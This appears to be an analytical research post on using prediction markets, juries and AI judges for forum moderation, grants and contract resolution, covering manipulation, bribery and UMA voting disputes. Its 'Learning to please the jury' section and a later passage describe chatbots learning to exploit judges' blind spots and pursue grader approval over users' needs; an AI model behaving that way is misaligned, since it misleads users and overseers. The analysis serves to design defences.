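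The proposed reward for evidence encourages evaluators to search for questions that only one of the two models gets right, because a question earns nothing if both get it right or both get it wrong. These questions are good for telling the models apart but are little help in estimating how often users would notice a difference. A company choosing a model to answer customers would also want to test the candidates on a random sample of its customers' questions.

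False evidence is a separate problem. The proofs assume that the market gives no weight to wrong, irrelevant or duplicate questions. Hossain and colleagues considered using peer prediction to vet the questions but rejected it because the vetters could also have bets on the result. They use a language model instead, and when a trader stakes money to dispute its ruling, the same model decides again. They acknowledge that the whole market could fail if this model does.

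An evidence market also needs questions with correct answers, so it suits comparing two models at mathematics or programming. To find out which model is better at recognising harassment, traders would have to submit posts with the right verdicts, and a jury, or someone else the forum trusts, would have to decide those verdicts.

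## How can the market or the ruling be manipulated?

The jury's verdicts determine which traders get paid, so traders have a reason to influence the jury. A scammer who doesn't care about trading profits can instead push the market price, because the forum acts on the market price for the 9,500 posts that no jury reads. A company that wants good ratings for its chatbot can train it to write answers that jurors like.

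### Pushing the price

Suppose traders have priced an obvious scam at 98 cents. The scammer bets against a breach until the price falls to 40 cents, so the forum leaves the post up. With *b* at $100, this costs the scammer $89.60. If the jury reads the post and finds a breach, the scammer loses all of it, and a trader who pushed the price back up to 98 cents makes the same amount in profit. Other traders therefore have a financial incentive to undo the manipulation.

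*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants the price to reach a particular target. The other traders don't know the target, but they correct for its expected value, so that value doesn't affect prices. The part they can't predict gives them a chance to profit, which increases the reward for being well informed. Prices can therefore be more accurate on average with a manipulator than without one. The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* also predicts that a real-money market will improve as people learn that more wealthy groups want to manipulate it.

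Laboratory experiments have given mixed results. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave some traders a stake in what outside observers would forecast after seeing the prices. These traders tried to distort prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that determined, well-funded manipulators could make the prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them.

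Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, found that manipulating a market's price can have lasting effects. They ran a field experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, where people traded in a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. In each market, they randomly chose to place a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, place one that lowered it by five, or do nothing. The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at about ten points and was still 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. The effects were less lasting in markets with more traders and on questions that another forecasting site also covered, which gave traders something to compare the price with. A follow-up with a currency redeemable for dollars had broadly similar results.

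Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points, so their results mainly apply to small markets. But even these averaged 27 traders, while a forum post might have one or two. Small pushes can also matter more on the forum, where moving a post's price from 52 to 47 cents decides whether the post stays up.

Refunds weaken the deterrent because the scammer loses money only if the jury reads the post. If it reads one post in twenty, the scammer's expected loss is 0.05 × 89.6, or about $4.50, so a scam that brings in $5 before anyone corrects the price is worth the risk. The expected reward for correcting the price is also only $4.50. Raising *b* twentyfold brings both figures back to about $90 for the same price change, but honest traders then need more capital. Restoring the price to 98 cents takes $340 when *b* is $100 and $6,800 when it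 is $2,000. Raising it above 50 cents, which is enough to hide the post, takes only $18 or $365 respectively, but the scammer can push it down again.

Buterin accepted that some manipulation would always get through. In the discussion below *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, he pointed out that if nobody bet in favour of scams, nobody would earn anything by betting against them. He also noted that a scammer gains by keeping a post visible longer. Manipulation just before the market closes is especially hard to correct. The forum could close each market at an unpredictable moment or act on the average price over the last day, although an average also responds more slowly to honest traders.

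### A project that buys its own contract

Deep Funding's operators also expect manipulators to lose money to better-informed traders. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a project that buys its own originality contract until the price implies 100% originality, so that it can keep its whole grant instead of sharing it with the software it depends on. Jurors later put its originality at 80%. Each contract then pays 80 cents, so the project loses up to 20 cents on every one it bought above that price. Traders who bought the opposite contract for less than 20 cents make a profit.

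Whether this deters the project depends on the size of its grant. At go-ethereum's price of 3.1%, raising originality from 80% to 100% would be worth $2,170. If the project paid an average of 90 cents a contract, it would lose 10 cents on each and would have to buy 21,700 contracts, for about $19,500, before its loss outweighed its gain. Trades in the whole round totaled only $1,500 when the operators published their example.

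If the jury never evaluates the project's originality, the project in effect gets its money back and keeps the larger grant. The maintainers of its dependencies lose out unless they or someone else notices the price and bets against it.

### How the operator's money changes the weights

The amount of money in the market maker can change the grants even if nobody is trying to cheat. Under Hanson's rule, a trader who spends $100 on yes shares at 50 cents raises the price to 82 cents if *b* is $100, but only to 55 cents if *b* is $1,000. If the price determined a project's share of $10,000 in grants, the same bet would bring the project an extra $3,200 with the smaller *b* and $480 with the larger.

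With enough well-funded traders, the price should end up in roughly the same place however much money the operator puts into the market. With few traders, a large amount largely protects the opening estimates, while a very small amount lets a wealthy project raise its own weight by buying. Deep Funding's operators acknowledge this "undue influence" and suggest trying a market maker whose depth grows as people trade. That would make early prices easy to move and later ones harder, but the operator would still have to choose how quickly the depth grows. Publishing that choice before trading starts would at least stop the operator from adjusting it to help a favourite.

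### Voters with money on the answer

Traders can profit from correcting a false price only if the verdict is honest. If a scammer also controls the jury, the scammer wins the bet and the traders who corrected the price lose their money. In 2018, Buterin wanted a large voting body as the judge because traders could be more confident that it wouldn't coordinate to cheat them. Disputes on Polymarket have since tested a system of this kind.

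Polymarket sends disputed contracts to UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency act as judges. Anyone can propose an answer by depositing $750, and anyone can challenge it (CoinDesk, 2025). After a second challenge, the token holders vote, with one vote per token. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the vote as "commit-reveal", meaning voters submit sealed answers and open them later. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners.

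Only 0.21% of Polymarket's markets reached this stage over 12 months, according to a company figure quoted in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026). Many disputes are also routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% concluded only that it was too early to settle the question.

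The 2025 Ukraine minerals contract was a much more serious failure. Users had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed "yes", but the token holders upheld that answer. Many users suspected a large holder of manipulating the vote. According to CoinDesk, Polymarket admitted the result was unexpected but denied that it was a "market failure" that called for refunds.

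Votes were concentrated enough for a few people to decide the result. *SoK* (2025) reports that UMA's five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the largest 13 controlled more than the 65% needed to win. A large holder may not need 65%, because voters on the losing side lose money. Voters who expect the large holder's answer to win therefore have a reason to vote for it even if they think it is wrong. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported in June 2026 that nine holders controlled half the voting power.

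The ruling on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, on which traders had bet more than $6 million, is harder to judge. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* explains that "official information" pointed to Maduro and a "consensus of credible reporting" to the opposition. UMA's voters chose the opposition candidate, Edmundo González. People who had bet on Maduro complained of theft, but because the two standards conflicted, either answer would have given some traders a plausible grievance. Vague wording also makes it easier for dishonest voters to escape blame, since nobody can prove that they voted wrongly.

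In June 2026, a dispute over an $85 million contract raised the question of who controls a contract's wording. The contract was about whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, had sold any in May. It had, but disclosed the sale only after the deadline, and UMA upheld "no". The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quotes a trader who argued that Polymarket had changed the rules and UMA's voters had to follow them. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026), published the following month, reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling contracts is open to manipulation.

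### How often do voters have bets?

Devor took a random sample of 50 Polymarket contracts that UMA had settled and found that 36 involved voters with live bets on the answer. In every case, their votes matched their bets. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis that found a voter with a direct financial stake in only about one dispute in five. Even with a sample of only 50, chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 72% and 20%, so the two newspapers probably counted stakes or linked accounts differently.

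A matching vote and bet don't prove dishonesty, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is "no" will both bet on it and vote for it. UMA's founder told Devor that the conflicted votes hadn't changed any of the outcomes. A better test would be to check whether conflicted voters were wrong more often than unconflicted ones on questions whose answers later became clear.

Voters can also profit by moving the price while the vote is under way. One $12 million contract was a bet on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. According to Devor, a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a "yes" vote on Discord, the chat service where UMA's voters debate, and the odds of "yes" climbed as high as 96.5%. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting of a conversation. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the contract settled as "no". There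 is no evidence that the first voter traded on the announcement, but anyone who knew of it in advance could have done so, because Polymarket keeps trading open during the vote. The forum avoids this by closing its markets before it draws the posts for the jury.

### Making a false ruling expensive

Polymarket says UMA's fines discourage voters from supporting a false answer. But UMA treats the winning answer as correct, so if an attacker wins the vote, UMA fines the honest voters on the losing side instead of the attacker. The attacker's main risk is that people lose trust in UMA and its token falls in value.

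In May 2026, all UMA tokens were worth about $46 million, so 65% of them would cost about $30 million at that price. Buying that many would push up the price, but an attacker needs only 65% of the tokens that vote, and a large holder already has some of them. Liu and colleagues compared the money at stake in 3,029 disputed contracts with the value of the tokens needed to control the vote at the time. In 24 cases, the possible gain exceeded the value of those tokens. That is less than 1% of the disputes, but an attacker can choose which ones to attack.

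Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone appeal a vote to a trusted reviewer by putting down a deposit. If the reviewer finds the vote wrong, the people who supported it lose their stake, which helps compensate the traders they harmed. The vote still stands, so winners can collect their money without waiting. A contract goes to a vote only if attackers could lose at least as much as they could gain. In simulations based on past disputes, a reward of about $120 attracted enough voters for 99% of the contracts that met this condition, assuming that checking an answer costs a voter $1 on average. The guarantee holds only if someone appeals every manipulated vote and the reviewer is right. It also doesn't apply when the question has no clear answer, as in Venezuela.

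Reality.eth, another blockchain service for settling questions, uses doubling deposits like those in the game described earlier, so an attacker has to risk more in each round to keep a false answer in place. A person who can't afford the next deposit can pay to send the question to an arbitrator, such as Kleros, if the question's creator has named one.

Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and a larger stake gives a better chance of being drawn. The losing side can pay to appeal to a jury with twice as many members plus one, so three jurors become seven and then fifteen. The table shows how often an attacker who controls part of the pool would win a majority, assuming that all the other jurors rule correctly.

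| Share of the pool under the attacker's control | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 15 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 21.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |

Appeals work well against an attacker with a small share of the juror pool but help one who controls most of it. On the forum, the attacker's share could be bribed volunteers or fake accounts. In Kleros, splitting a stake among several accounts doesn't improve the odds of selection, so fake accounts are pointless, but a rich attacker can buy more tokens. If the forum gives each volunteer an equal chance of selection, money doesn't buy votes directly, but the forum has to check that each volunteer is a different person.

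### Secret votes and trading bans

Paying jurors for agreeing with the majority makes them easier to bribe. Suppose each juror earns $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises $11 to anyone who votes "no breach" if that side loses. A juror who votes "no breach" now gets $10 if that side wins and $11 if it loses, while one who votes "breach" gets $10 or nothing. If every juror takes the offer, "no breach" wins and the briber pays nothing. Jurors paid a flat fee could still be bribed, but honest jurors would no longer lose money when others accept the bribe.

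A briber needs to know how people voted, so a permanently secret ballot makes bribes riskier to offer. Sealed votes that voters later open, as in UMA, protect against copying but not against a bribe paid afterwards. They also can't stop a voter from announcing a choice early, as happened with the Trump–Xi contract. But permanent secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for conflicts of interest. The newspapers could compare UMA votes with bets only because both were public. The forum could keep individual votes secret from the public but let an independent auditor see them, although bribers might then target the auditor.

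The forum can also ban jurors from betting on the posts they judge. Because it draws the posts after trading closes, it can check each juror's bets and replace anyone with a stake. The ban won't catch a juror who bets through a friend or a second account, and it may exclude some of the best-informed people. Chepkova reports that a UMA group removed a prominent member over allegations of market manipulation. He admitted to regularly voting on contracts he had bet on and said that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He may have a point about obscure political questions, where few people study the rules unless they have money at stake, but his argument is much weaker for a forum that can train and pay volunteers to judge harassment.

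Manipulators can sometimes change the outcome by altering the evidence, without approaching the jurors. According to a16z crypto, one contract on territory in Ukraine depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. A poster on the forum could also edit an insult before the jury sees it. The forum should therefore show jurors a saved copy of the post and its thread, though it can't preserve every outside page that a post relies on.

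### Does spreading influence make bribery less worthwhile?

Buterin argues that spreading influence over many small decisions makes bribery less worthwhile. A committee of three that hands out $350,000 in a single vote is an attractive target because bribing two members is enough to control all the money. If dozens of jurors each make a few comparisons, a bribe buys much less influence, and the briber has to approach more people who might report it.

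Bribing a juror is worth more when there are fewer verdicts for each project. Suppose the jurors' weights set the grants directly, and a project with 1% of the weight is due $3,500. The project bribes one juror to raise an answer in its favour from 5 to 999. Under least squares, the bribe is worth about $700 with 28 comparisons per project, as in Deep Funding's trial, and more than $9,000 with four, as in the new round. Either Huber loss or a limit on the ratios that jurors can give would reduce both figures.

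Dividing the work into small decisions also doesn't help if the same people make all of them. Suppose UMA-style voters have staked $10 million and an attacker controls 65% of it, or $6.5 million. A contract that would bring the attacker $2 million isn't worth losing that stake. But if ten such contracts come up for a vote in the same week, the attacker can gain $20 million while losing the same $6.5 million. Liu and colleagues' protocol would let three of these contracts, worth $6 million to the attacker, go ahead together and make the rest wait.

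The claim is weakest when a few verdicts decide how software treats thousands of other cases. Suppose 200 of the forum's 10,000 posts are adverts for one company, and jurors read ten of them. Two moderation models are equally good except that one hides all the adverts and the other leaves them all up. If honest jurors would unanimously reject the adverts, the company could get the forum to choose the second model by changing six verdicts, which takes 24 of the week's 3,500 jury votes, or less than 1%. The forum would then leave up all the adverts that jurors hadn't read. The forum can make this attack harder by drawing posts and jurors late and keeping jurors' names secret until they have voted. It could also have a second jury review verdicts that would change which model wins.

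### Learning to please the jury

None of these defences helps if honest jurors prefer the wrong answer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a supplement prevents migraines, and the studies conflict. An answer that describes the conflict has a 60% chance of the jury's approval. Because jurors can't easily check the studies, a confident answer that picks a side has a 75% chance, although it is right only half the time. Traders who know how the jury tends to rule will price the two answers at 60 and 75 cents. If the chatbot's developer uses these prices as a reward in training, the chatbot will learn to sound confident.

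More accurate prices make this problem worse. If a jury reads only one answer in twenty, the developer has few verdicts to train on, but if a market predicts the jury's verdicts well, its prices can be used to reward the chatbot for exploiting the jury's weaknesses on every answer. Publishing jurors' past verdicts has a similar drawback, because it helps traders forecast new verdicts but also helps developers train models that appeal to those jurors.

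A chatbot can learn to please jurors without any information about them, because training reinforces whatever earns approval. It may also learn to infer what jurors want and give them that, even when it has evidence that users need something else.

A developer could keep the market's prices out of training and use them only to decide which version of a chatbot to release. This weakens the pressure to please the jury but doesn't remove it. If the developer tries fifty versions and releases the one with the highest price, that version may just be the best at impressing jurors.

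The forum can check for this problem by having specialists spend an hour on each of 20 randomly chosen answers a week. Suppose the jury's approval rate rises from 70% to 85% over several months, while the share of answers that specialists find correct stays at 65%. The chatbot is probably getting better at persuading jurors but not at answering questions. After ten weeks, the specialists would have checked 200 answers, enough to estimate the share that are correct to within about seven percentage points. The forum shouldn't let developers train on these findings, or the chatbot may also learn to exploit the specialists' blind spots.

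## Could AI judges replace the human jury?

An AI judge would be cheap enough to rule on all 10,000 of the forum's posts, so the forum wouldn't need traders to predict verdicts it couldn't afford. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in the a16z crypto essay on disputed contracts that AI judges should also settle the contracts people already trade. The venture capital firm a16z invests in this industry, and Hall works with its research lab and advises blockchain projects, so neither is neutral.

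Under Hall's proposal, whoever creates a contract specifies the exact version of a language model, its prompt and the sources it may consult. A blockchain records these choices before trading opens, so nobody can secretly change them. Traders who dislike the choices can choose not to trade. When the contract ends, the model runs with that prompt and its answer determines who gets paid.

Traders would know the whole procedure in advance, and the judge would have no money on the result, unlike many of UMA's voters. Hall gives no figure for the cost. Tarun Kota's Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, puts UMA's own AI resolver at about half a cent a ruling, which would come to $50 for the forum's 10,000 posts. (The thesis gives that resolver's accuracy as about 90% in one chapter and 78% in another.)

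Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes but argues that they only have to be predictable, because traders can then allow for them. This protects traders better than it protects people who use the price as a forecast. Suppose an event is 90% likely, but the model misses one in five events that do happen. Well-informed traders will price the contract at 72 cents, and an outsider who reads this as the chance of the event will underestimate it by 18 percentage points.

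### Varying answers, planted sources and ageing models

The same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket contracts, running each model three times per contract. Qwen Max gave the same answer every time on 96% of contracts, DeepSeek V3.1 on 88% and GPT-4o on only 64%. If a single run of GPT-4o had settled each contract, about one in nine would have been decided differently from its most common answer. Taking the majority answer from several runs would mostly fix this, and each run costs only half a cent.

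DeepSeek's majority answer matched UMA's final ruling on 89.6% of the contracts, the best result of the five. This is less impressive than it looks, partly because traders still think some of UMA's rulings were wrong. Wen and colleagues told the models to search only for information from before the vote but don't describe blocking later pages, so a model may sometimes have found the ruling. They also don't report how often a judge that always answered "no" would have matched.

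Hall lists planted evidence as one weakness. If the prompt names a small news site, someone can try to get a false story onto it, so he recommends drawing on several independent sources. But publishing the model and the prompt also lets an attacker test drafts on the judge until one works. With an election contract, the attacker still has to get the text published somewhere the model will read. A spammer on the forum doesn't, because the spammer writes the post that the model will judge. The forum could keep the prompt secret, but then traders would no longer know the rules, which was the main attraction.

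A fixed model also becomes outdated, a problem Hall doesn't list. A contract created today may not end for two years. By then much better models will exist, attackers will have had two years to find the old one's weak points, and the company that made it may have switched it off. A blockchain record proves which model the contract named, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep that model running. A model with public weights avoids being switched off this way because anyone can keep a copy. Otherwise the contract needs a rule for choosing a successor and someone to apply it.

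The basic design also lacks an appeals process. Kota gives an example of a mistake that an appeal could fix in minutes with one news story. All three models in the test answered "no" when asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources that the search engine returned mentioned him. The forum could let the AI ruling stand by default and send a case to human jurors when the losing side puts down a deposit, which would keep most of the savings.

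### Does a panel of models do better than one?

Kota compared single models with panels on 1,189 questions from KalshiBench. This benchmark, introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025), takes questions from the Kalshi exchange whose answers became known only after the models' training. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each received the question, the contract's rules and the same set of up to ten search results. (The thesis calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 nano in its methods and GPT-4o in its results.)

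| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 59.0% |
| Worst single model | 81.2% |
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority of three independent answers | 82.9% |
| Independent answers weighted by stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read one another's reasoning | 76.1% |

The weighted vote beat the best single model by about 12 questions out of 1,189. If the three models had made unrelated mistakes, a majority would have been right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time.

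Discussion hardly changed the models' answers, so Kota's explanation for the result, that confidently wrong models talked the others out of correct answers, doesn't hold up. After reading one another's reasoning, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The final scores imply that each model was right only about 75% or 76% of the time before any discussion, compared with 81% or 82% in the separate test of independent answers. A difference in the prompts may account for some of the drop, though the thesis doesn't test this. The opening prompt in the discussion test told models to answer "based only on the evidence provided", while the prompt for independent answers left out the word "only". Discussion took at least six model calls a question instead of three, but Kota didn't measure the cost of either method in dollars.

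The panel's most useful output was its disagreement. When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. All three agreed with high average confidence on 563 of the 1,189 questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. On the other 626, the majority was right about 70% of the time. If people checked those 626, they could catch up to 191 of the panel's 203 mistakes with a little over half the work of checking everything. Kota chose the confidence threshold using the same questions, so it might do somewhat worse on new ones.

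The operator would have to run the panel first to find the hard cases. Wen and colleagues asked models to predict from a contract's wording whether anyone would dispute it, and the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Accuracy depended more on a question's subject than on the method used to judge it. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a single-model system that first rewrites each question with precise dates. According to Kota, that system scored 99.7% on sports and 84% on politics. Chainlink sells oracle services, and it tested the system only on heavily traded contracts, which get a lot of news coverage.

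### When every model gives the same wrong answer

A panel can't flag a mistake that all its members share. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives a formula for how often this will happen. It needs three measurements: the models' average accuracy *a*, the correlation *ρ* between their errors, and the chance *s* that a model that is wrong picks the most tempting wrong answer. With *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1, the chance that three models all give the same wrong answer is:

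*s*³ × (1 − *a*) × ((1 − *a*)*k* + 1)/(*k* + 1) × ((1 − *a*)*k* + 2)/(*k* + 2)

The factor (1 − *a*) is the chance that one model is wrong. The two fractions are the chances that a second and then a third model are also wrong, taking into account that a question the others got wrong is probably hard. The *s*³ is the chance that all three give the same wrong answer.

Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If a question has many possible wrong answers and *s* is 0.3, all three give the same wrong answer only 0.2% of the time. A yes-no question has just one wrong answer, so *s* is 1 and the figure rises to 8.8%, compared with 0.8% if the errors were unrelated. Agreement between models is therefore weakest as evidence on yes-no questions, such as the forum's question of whether a post breaks the rules.

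Kota's test, which wasn't part of Liu's study, is a good check of the formula. With an average accuracy of 82% and an average correlation of 0.6, the three models should be unanimously wrong on 9.6% of questions. They were unanimously wrong on 114 of 1,189, also 9.6%.

Liu tested panels of four models from different companies on seven sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems. The full version of the law predicted the panel's accuracy to within 2.8 percentage points on average, though its prediction was almost 10 points too high on one set of 30 competition problems. The four models all agreed on 85% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, and were right on 99.5% of those. A unanimous panel was right only 76.9% of the time on graduate-level science questions. The panel got just 37% of all the science questions right, far below what models of this strength usually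 score, so the way Liu ran or graded that test may have added to the errors.

Liu also found a way to save money by having two models answer every problem and calling the other two only if the first two disagree. On the 500 mathematics problems, this matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 model calls per problem instead of four.

The panel members solved each problem themselves and never saw one another's work. On 30 competition problems, the panel chose the right answer from twelve attempts 56.7% of the time, compared with 30% for the model that had written the attempts. But the method depends on answers that a program can compare, such as a number, a letter or the output of some code. Four models asked for the best possible apology letter will write four different letters, so a mismatch between them is uninformative.

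### What models reveal when they bet

Kota's models stated how confident they were, whereas those in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) placed bets. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three other models predicted whether each answer would be right. In half the runs, the predicting models also bet play money at even odds, starting with a million coins and risking up to 100,000 on each prediction.

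Betting raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5%, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.089). The size of the bets was more informative:

| Coins staked | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

An operator could use such stakes to decide which answers people should check. But the bets may mostly show that the models had worked out which competitors were strong. Four of the six competitors answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Someone who always predicted success for the four and failure for the two, without looking at the questions, would have been right 86% of the time. The betting models also received the results after each round of 25 questions, so they were learning from a known ground truth.

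Todasco didn't test whether betting reveals more than simply asking for a probability. Bets at even odds are also a poor way to elicit probabilities, because a bettor who wants only to maximise average winnings should stake as much as possible on anything more than 50% likely. A proper scoring rule would have avoided this problem.

### Questions of fact and questions of quality

Better searching will usually settle a question of fact, such as whether Glen Powell hosted a television show. Deciding whether a review is harassment, or which of two research proposals is better, requires a standard as well as evidence. Some contracts that look factual also depend on a standard. Traders traded more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. Anyone could see his dark jacket and trousers in photographs, but traders argued about what counts as a suit. A fixed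 model could apply one meaning of the word consistently, which would help somewhat, but it couldn't find out by searching which meaning the traders had in mind.

The models are much weaker at judging quality, at least when human experts set the standard. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The researchers discussed their scores in pairs and could then revise them. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher, feeling strongly confident, scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Scores from other researchers favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, favoured it 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models were indistinguishable from chance.

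Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking among them means little. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance here.

Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals moved the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. That looks more like a consistent bias than an inability to judge, and a better prompt might remove much of it.

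The 77% for humans also needs care because it describes unusually clear cases. Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so Baig and colleagues measured agreement between people. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them.

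Using an AI judge for quality also changes what developers' models are optimized for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. If an AI judge chose which chatbot answers to display on the forum, a model like this would have a large advantage over one that was merely helpful.

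### Courts for AI agents

Businesses are nevertheless planning AI courts, mostly for disputes that are too small or too frequent for human courts. For example, one company's AI agent might hire another's to translate 500 product descriptions, then refuse to release the payment. Pulzo's *Nace Internet Court* (2026) announced a standard called Internet Court in July, meant to arbitrate disputes between AI agents in automated commerce. The payments company Circle has outlined a similar system for its Arc blockchain. According to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026), the plan combines AI jurors or arbitrators with human arbitrators, who would review an agent's disputed work and decide whether to release payment. Circle's chief executive did not describe the system as live in October 2026.

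The evidence above suggests such courts will do well on some parts of a case and badly on others. A program can check whether 500 translations arrived on time. Their quality, such as whether they read naturally, is harder to judge, and the seller's agent may have written them to score well with an AI judge.

Objection AI, an earlier venture that ruled on human disputes, did not last long. It launched with backing from the investor Peter Thiel to judge claims made in the media, and its site then went dark (Parmar, 2026, *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*).

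### Where the trusted signal comes from

Vitalik Buterin responds to the idea of doing without people by saying that any such system needs an initial signal that everyone trusts. He thinks this signal should probably come from human jurors, each with help from language models.

This is persuasive as long as the jurors are at least as good at the task as the models, which is still true of a lot of ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

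The case for giving a human jury the final say is less persuasive where AI is more accurate. Suppose an AI model is right about 90% of yes-or-no medical questions and a human jury about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 74 questions in 100. Of the other 26, the AI is right on 18 and the jury on eight. If the jury's verdict is final, the forum loses 18 correct answers and gains eight. A contest scored against the jury would also rank this AI below a rival that had learned to copy the jury's mistakes.

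For some tasks, a measured result can replace the jury. *TasteVal* (2026) aims to measure how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human experts. A test of this skill could run the chosen experiments and score what they reveal, so a panel's opinion of the choices wouldn't matter. Baig and colleagues instead scored models against expert opinion, and the models did worse than the experts. The models may be worse judges of research, or expert opinion may poorly predict which research will succeed. Carrying out a few dozen of the proposals would help show which explanation is right.

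When results arrive too late or cost too much, language models can help a jury judge more than it could alone. For example, a model can find an obscure study on a drug interaction that a juror would never have found, and the juror can then check the model's description of the study against the relevant page. But if jurors adopt the model's conclusion without checking it, as some did in the fact-checking experiment described earlier, their verdicts only reflect the model's output, and the forum is paying them to repeat it.

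The forum also has to know that the model is better before it stops deferring to the jury. It can only learn this from cases whose answers it has established in some other way, such as later test results or long investigation by specialists. So Buterin is right that the system needs a trusted starting point, but on questions of fact that starting point doesn't have to be a jury. On harassment it probably does, because the forum's rules exist to keep out behaviour its members don't want. A model may apply those rules more consistently than seven volunteers can, but the members still have to decide what the rules should forbid.

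## When is a market worth its cost over a panel alone?

Suppose the forum starts paying its jurors, and each verdict costs $50. Jury verdicts on all 10,000 posts would cost $500,000. Verdicts on a 2% sample would cost $10,000, so using a market for the other posts saves money only if its subsidy, capital and administration cost less than $490,000, or $49 for each of the 10,000 posts. The forum could also use a simple average of several AI models' forecasts of the verdict instead of a market.

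The table assumes that a market costs $20,000 to run, which covers accounts, payments and disputes. It also assumes that the forum buys ten AI forecasts of each post at half a cent per forecast, the price Kota gives for an AI ruling.

| Design | Jury | Subsidy or AI fees | Running the market | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury on every post | $500,000 | – | – | $500,000 |
| 2% sample, market that pays enough for human traders | $10,000 | up to $693,000 | $20,000 | up to $723,000 |
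| 2% sample, market that pays enough only for AI traders | $10,000 | up to $6,900 | $20,000 | up to $36,900 |
| 2% sample, average of ten AI forecasts | $10,000 | $500 | – | $10,500 |

The larger subsidy gives traders the same expected profit as *b* = $100 would if the jury read every post, and the smaller one matches *b* = $1. At the larger subsidy, paying people to predict the jury can cost more than paying the jury. Good opening odds would make the subsidy much smaller. If every post looked 5% likely to be a breach, opening the markets at those odds would limit the expected subsidy to at most $199,000. Borrowing a $693,000 reserve for a week at 5% a year would add less than $700 to the forum's costs, but traders must also fund their own stakes.

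The cheaper market costs far less than full review but $26,400 more than the AI average. The forum could instead spend that money on 528 extra verdicts for posts where the AI models disagree or lack confidence. If the average is wrong on 30% of those posts, as Kota's panel was, the jury would correct about 158 mistakes. The market is therefore the better purchase only if it cuts the error rate on unread posts by more than 1.6 percentage points.

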